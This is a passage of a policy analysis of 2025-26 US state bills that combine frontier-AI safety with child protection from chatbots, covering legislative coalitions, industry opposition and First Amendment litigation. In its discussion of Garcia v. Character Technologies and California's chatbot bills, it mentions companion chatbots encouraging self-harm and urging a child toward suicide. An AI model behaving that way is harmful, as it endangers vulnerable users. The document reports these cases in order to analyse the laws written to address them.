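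Tennessee's bill also failed despite the changes. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that the House passed HB 1898 by 94 votes to 0 on April 16. But the Senate had sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee the day before, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists that version as dead on April 24. The reason is unclear. Senators may have run out of time, or the White House or the industry may have objected in private. No House member voted against the bill in committee or on final passage, so it is unlikely that any civil-liberties group ran an effective public campaign against it.

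### Taking the two halves apart

In Nebraska, the trade association CCIA (Computer & Communications Industry Association, 2026) opposed LB 1083, telling legislators that it wrongly merged frontier safety and child safety into a single plan when the two needed "fundamentally different regulatory approaches". It preferred LB 1185, a bill on chatbots alone. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists Google and local business groups as testifying for that bill and lists no opponents.

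The same committee heard both bills on February 9 and approved both with no votes against. The Secure AI Project and the state attorney general's office supported LB 1083, which the legislature then postponed indefinitely on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). CCIA's opposition can't be attributed to the child-safety provisions, since it had also opposed California's SB 53 unless it was amended. But the hearing shows how easily the industry can endorse rules for children without endorsing the frontier rules.

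Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which covers only catastrophic risk. It passed the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by early July. Its sponsor, Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also introduced SB 3261, which would have required a joint "public safety and child protection plan" from frontier developers with $500 million in revenue and from chatbot companies with $25 million. SB 3261 had not passed the Senate by mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026), and it is unclear whether EFF or the ACLU's Illinois affiliate took a position on it.

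Duball and White (2026) report in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that SB 315 will require annual outside audits, the first such rule in any state. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. SB 315 and SB 3261 offer the best single comparison available, since they had the same state, year and sponsor, and the frontier-only SB 315 succeeded even though it was stricter than SB 53. The comparison does not show that the child-safety provisions caused SB 3261 to fail, because Edly-Allen may have put her effort into the bill the companies supported.

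New York also handled the subjects separately. Its 2025 RAISE Act covers frontier developers, and the version the legislature passed gave them 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. In 2026 the state put new child-safety rules for online platforms into its budget, without requiring age verification.

Connecticut is the exception, because it enacted a combined bill. SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026, gives employees of frontier developers a way to report risks anonymously and bars minors from using AI companions, the kind of ban that EFF opposes in the federal GUARD Act. Senator James Maroney needed three years and a compromise with Lamont to pass the bill, and its frontier provisions are much less extensive than those in Illinois.

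Three frontier-only bills became law while four combined bills failed or stalled, but the states differ too much for this to show that combining the two issues hurts a bill's chances. California, New York and Illinois have Democratic governors and legislatures, while Republicans run Utah and Tennessee and dominate Nebraska's officially nonpartisan legislature. Republican legislators had more reason to listen to the Trump White House. Frontier-only bills fail as well. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor to SB 53.

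### Where EFF did appear

California publishes lists of the groups for and against each bill, which allows a more direct comparison. In 2025 its legislature considered SB 53 and two bills on children and chatbots. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind known minors to take breaks. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm.

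| Bill | Subject | Opponents on record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Both | White House, TechNet, Abundance Institute, Libertas Institute | Died in March 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Both | CCIA | Postponed indefinitely in April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI | Nine business groups, four of them "unless amended" | Law |
| California SB 243 | Children and chatbots | Four business groups and EFF | Law |
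| California AB 1064 | Children and chatbots | Six business groups | Vetoed |

The list of SB 53's opponents is encouraging for AI-risk advocates who want to keep AI risk and child safety separate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, lists only business groups as opponents. In the main joint letter, opponents complained about trade secrets, fines and the exemption for smaller developers, and the long extract in the analysis contains no free-speech argument.

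More than 50 organizations supported the bill, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and ParentsTogether Action, although it had no child-safety provisions. Two privacy groups, Oakland Privacy and the Center for Digital Democracy, also supported it. AI-risk advocates thus got much of the coalition that a combined bill is supposed to attract without combining the two issues. Encode in turn supported AB 1064.

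EFF opposed SB 243 from the spring of 2025 until the final vote. In a statement reprinted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), it argued that the required protocol regulates speech based on its content and is too vague about what a company must do to avoid penalties. It also argued that the bill's warning that chatbots may not suit some minors is unconstitutionally broad. None of these objections depends on age checks, and SB 243's special rules for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor.

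Utah's child protection plan is similar enough to SB 243's protocol that EFF could have made some of the same objections to it, so EFF's absence from the Utah hearing does not imply approval. Similarly, EFF dislikes rules like the one in AB 1064, which from 2027 would have required companies to determine that a user was not a child before offering an unrestricted companion chatbot. Yet the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025) does not list EFF among the bill's opponents. The ACLU is absent from the lists for all three California bills.

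Industry made the privacy argument instead. In a letter asking for a veto, a coalition led by CCIA (2025) warned that companies would withdraw chatbots from California unless they could use "intrusive and privacy-violating age verification". This shows a drawback of combining the subjects. Trade associations have to defend trade secrets when they fight SB 53, but they can claim to defend users' privacy when they fight a chatbot bill, whether or not EFF also opposes it.

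It is unclear how much EFF's opposition matters, since the Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1. Late amendments weakened the bill, for example by removing outside audits, and lost it supporters who wanted stricter rules. Tech Oversight told the sponsor in *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025) that the changes gave parents "a false sense of protection". CCIA and another trade group came to support the bill as an alternative to AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. In a combined bill, concessions to industry on chatbots could drive away the child-safety groups whose support was the reason for combining the two issues.

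### Common causes

AI-risk, child-safety and privacy groups have found it easier to unite in opposition. The wide coalition that defeated federal preemption in 2025 did not have to agree on which laws the states should pass. In 2026 EFF and the ACLU opposed the KIDS Act, as did 44 state attorneys general, who, Duball and White report, feared that it would prevent states from enforcing their own children's privacy laws.

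OpenAI's proposed ballot measure in California, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, provoked a similar alliance. In March 2026 EPIC joined child-safety advocates and technology-policy groups in a letter asking the company to withdraw it. They objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. They also argued that a company facing at least seven lawsuits from families over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations should not write its own rules. EPIC has also published a model chatbot bill and offered to work with California's legislators, so at least one prominent privacy group wants a chatbot law.

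## Would a combined bill face First Amendment lawsuits that a frontier-only bill avoids?

Connecticut enacted its combined bill only in 2026, so the best guide to how courts would treat one is how they have treated each half separately. Trade associations have repeatedly sued over state laws that limit what minors can do online, and they would probably sue over a combined bill with such limits. A frontier-only bill avoids those suits but still has to satisfy the First Amendment, because requiring a company to publish a safety plan compels it to speak. Elon Musk's company xAI is already fighting a California disclosure law on that ground.

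### How courts choose a standard

The outcome of a First Amendment lawsuit often depends on how strictly the court examines the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for laws that compel speech. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

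Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Under the most lenient standard, named after the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they judge under this standard.

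Another form of intermediate scrutiny covers laws that burden speech only as a side effect. Under the test in LexPlug's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, such a law must advance important interests unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Challengers therefore try to show that a law targets content or forces a company to voice opinions. States reply that the law regulates conduct or requires the company to state only facts about a product.

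### Limits on access

In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold Texas's age checks for websites with sexual material, which a trade association for the adult industry had challenged. The Court had ruled against a federal law with a similar purpose in 2004, but this time it used a less stringent test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). The majority held that the Texas law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* criticizes the decision as driven by the outcome the justices wanted.

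*Paxton* concerned material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see. Most of what a social network or a general-purpose chatbot offers is lawful for a 15-year-old, so the ruling does not settle whether a state can require age checks on those services, and lower courts disagree on that question.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and TikTok, has brought most of these cases. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the age checks and parental consent in Nebraska's social media law but kept a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's messages (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). In February another judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026).

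But that same June, the federal appeals court for Ohio sided with the state on a law requiring some platforms to get a parent's permission before a child under 16 opens an account. Masnick and Gellis of *Techdirt* had feared that *Paxton* would spread beyond pornography, and they see this ruling as an example. In October, NetChoice was preparing to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

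The Supreme Court has also let Texas enforce a law requiring age verification and parental consent for app downloads. *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (Totenberg and Martin, 2026) reports that the lawsuits continue in lower courts, so the July order did not decide whether the law is constitutional. CCIA, the trade association that opposed Nebraska's combined bill, sued over Utah's app-store law in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah’s App Store Age Gate Law Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026).

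Warning labels have done worse in court than age checks. In the *Paxton* litigation, an appeals court upheld Texas's age checks but struck down its mandatory health warnings as compelled speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. When NetChoice (2026) asked a court to block Minnesota's social media warnings, it cited a ruling that blocked Colorado's. It has since sued over California's. The GUARD Act's half-hourly reminder that a chatbot is not human would be easier to defend, since nobody disputes that it is true.

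Most plaintiffs in these cases are industry groups, although a student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, and several minors also sued over the Texas app-store law. Even if EFF, the ACLU and FIRE agreed to stay neutral on a combined bill, NetChoice or CCIA could still sue. AI developers can also sue in their own names, as xAI did in July 2026 when it challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" apps (Techdirt, *Judge To xAI*, 2026).

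### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If the First Amendment does not protect what a chatbot says, a state has much more freedom to regulate chatbots for children. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

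The ruling was narrow. The Free Speech Center reports that the judge was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and that she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. A company could therefore challenge a ban on minors using companion chatbots even if the chatbot has no right to speak. The case has settled, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so an appeals court will not review her decision.

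Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a person who intends to communicate something. They cited an old case in which a court doubted that a talking cat named Blackie had free-speech rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. The company called the comparison misplaced. FIRE argued that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE has the stronger argument at least when a user asks for information, since a reader's interest in an answer about contraception or politics doesn't depend on who wrote it. Its position is harder to defend when a companion chatbot urges a child toward suicide, although calling that output speech would not automatically protect the company from liability.

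A California ruling from August 2026 may help the states. The judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds, reasoning that personalized feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A chatbot's answers also depend on what the user types, but the chatbot writes new sentences and its developer trains it to prefer some answers over others, so the comparison is imperfect. The next test may come from California's new child-safety laws, which require AI companies to have guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm (Law360, *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*).

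This dispute also matters to AI-risk advocates who don't work on child safety. The senators negotiating over catastrophic risk in September wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model. If a model's output is speech, a developer could argue that blocking the release bans speech before anyone has heard it. The government would answer that it was judging whether the model could help build a weapon, not the opinions in its output. That is a good answer, but if courts followed Conway, the developer couldn't make the speech argument in the first place.

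### Safety reports as compelled speech

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of two reporting laws in 2024. The first, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, made online services report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the court applied strict scrutiny after holding that these reports were not commercial speech, because businesses had to give opinions on the risk that children would see harmful content.

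Musk's X brought the second case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had required platforms to report how their rules defined and addressed hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The court again applied strict scrutiny. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* explains that a company's beliefs on such subjects do not become commercial speech just because it writes them into a moderation policy. But the judges suggested that a state could require platforms to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

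A report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon differs from both cases because it concerns the developer's own product and doesn't require the developer to say which lawful opinions are harmful. However, a Ninth Circuit decision of November 9, 2026 shows that a risk-report requirement can fail in court even when it has nothing to do with online content.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two California climate-disclosure laws. A divided court allowed the state to enforce the first, which requires companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it applied strict scrutiny to the second law, which requires reports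 on climate-related financial risk, and found it likely unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

The incident reports in SB 53 resemble the emissions figures, because they describe events that have already happened at the company. The published risk assessments are closer to the climate-risk reports. California could reply that companies can test an existing model but can't measure what a future legislature will do. That reply will fit some assessments better than others. A test can show whether a model can write working malware, but deciding whether that ability amounts to a catastrophic risk takes judgment.

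The court also credited studies that helped the state, in which mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions reduced those emissions by about 7% to 8%. Frontier-AI laws are too new for comparable studies. For the climate-risk reports, the court said California could regulate emissions directly instead of compelling speech about them. By that logic, a rule requiring safety tests or secure storage of model weights might be easier to defend than one requiring a company to publish its opinion of the danger.

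### The case for lenient review

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that courts should apply *Zauderer* to factual reports about AI products, as they long did for other businesses. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit used that standard to uphold a local rule making retailers warn customers about carrying phones close to the body. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court said the rule didn't force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. But courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because the science was in dispute. Experts also disagree about the risk of losing control of an AI model, so a developer could easily call a report on it controversial.

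xAI's lawsuit is the first big test of the argument for AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block it. He reasoned that the summaries would help the public choose between competing models, which made them commercial speech, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts. He used intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, however, and warned that xAI might still win.

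The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. No one appears to have sued over SB 53, and neither Transformer nor Sokhansanj and Arnold mention a suit against the RAISE Act. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who organized a brief supporting California, expects the state to win.

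Some civil-liberties groups are on California's side. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. EPIC joined Rashkovich's brief, along with several child-safety organizations and Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the AI-risk groups that endorsed Blackburn's draft. AI-risk advocates would have a harder time getting civil-liberties groups' help for a law that also made every chatbot user show identification.

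### Utah's HB 286, clause by clause

Utah's combined bill died before anyone could challenge it in court, but its text can still serve as an example. Suppose legislators had also required chatbot companies to verify every user's age before a conversation could begin. The table ranks the clauses from least to most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. The rankings rest on analogies with the rulings above, and a judge could well disagree with some of them.

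| Clause | Closest comparison | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Ordinary employment law | Very low |
| Reports of catastrophic-risk incidents | Companies' own emissions, which California may make them report | Low |
| Public safety plan | Existing company policies, which *X Corp.* suggests a state may make companies disclose | Low to moderate |
| Ban on misleading statements about risk | Laws against deceptive advertising | Low to moderate |
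| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate-risk reports, which the Ninth Circuit blocked | Moderate |
| Reports of child safety incidents | Partly factual, but companies must judge how a human's conduct would look | Moderate |
| Child protection plan and risk summaries | Reports on risks to children, which the Ninth Circuit blocked | Moderate to high |
| Hypothetical age verification | Nebraska's age checks, which a judge blocked, and Ohio's consent rule, which survived | High |

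Several features of the frontier clauses would help them in court. A developer would set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the state would not dictate the company's view of the risk. The developer could also remove trade secrets from anything it published, which would answer some of xAI's complaints about AB 2013. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But the ban covers any statement about the risks, which could include an executive's essay as well as an advertisement, and a court would protect the essay more strongly.

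The child protection plan is more exposed because it resembles the reports at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. Utah could fairly have replied that California wanted companies to assess content children might come across, while HB 286 dealt with a chatbot's own behavior and borrowed its standard from the law on human conduct. That reply is strong for a chatbot that coaches a child in self-harm but weaker for "severe emotional distress", because whether a conversation causes distress depends largely on what the chatbot says.

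The age check would be the easiest part to challenge in court. It would also affect the rights of adult users, who would have to identify themselves before using a chatbot for lawful purposes. Without it, the main potential plaintiffs would be a few large developers, some of whom might not want to be seen suing over child safety or catastrophic risk. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with AB 2013 while xAI fought it, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

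Utah is in a different federal circuit, the Tenth, so the California rulings would have been persuasive there but not binding. The appeal over Colorado's warning labels is before the Tenth Circuit, and its decision could be a better guide to compelled speech for Utah's legislators than the California rulings.

### If a court strikes down the child-safety half

If a court struck down a combined bill's child-safety rules, the frontier rules would survive only if they were severable. Courts generally ask whether the rest of the law can work on its own and whether the legislature would have wanted it without the invalid part. Utah's HB 286 should have met this test easily. It put the public safety plan and the child protection plan in separate sections, and it included a clause keeping the rest of the law in force if a court found any part invalid. A judge could remove the age check and the child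 protection plan and leave the catastrophic-risk rules almost unchanged.

A single plan covering both subjects, such as the one in Illinois's SB 3261, would be harder for a judge to divide. The judge might have to strike words from within a single duty and guess what the legislature would have wanted. If sponsors won over reluctant colleagues by presenting the bill as child protection, a challenger could also argue that the legislature would never have passed the frontier rules alone. A severability clause would considerably weaken that argument.

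Challengers often attack only the part they dislike. NetChoice notes in a footnote that its Minnesota suit targets one section of a much larger act. In Nebraska, the parental dashboard survived even though the age checks did not. The climate case is less reassuring, because the Ninth Circuit sent it back for the trial judge to decide whether the emissions rules could be separated. WilmerHale warns that if they can't be, California could lose even the reports that the appeals court had just approved.

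A frontier-AI rule that survives a lawsuit may still take effect late. Newsom signed the climate laws in 2023, and business groups sued the next year (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The Ninth Circuit blocked the risk reports while it considered the case, and its 2026 ruling is still preliminary. A similar delay for a frontier-AI law would last through several generations of models. Separate sections in a combined bill reduce this risk, since a judge can pause the age checks while the incident reports begin on time. The state's lawyers would still have to defend both halves, and Rashkovich considers the cost of such challenges significant even when the state wins.

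Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that a badly designed statute may lose in court and set a precedent that endangers better ones. They trace part of the present uncertainty to a 2018 Supreme Court case about pregnancy centers and abortion. A combined bill would add to that risk if its child protection plan led a court to rule broadly against all safety reports. But AI-risk advocates can't escape such precedents by keeping child safety out of their own bills. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law unrelated to frontier AI, and lawyers defending SB 53 would still have to deal with it.
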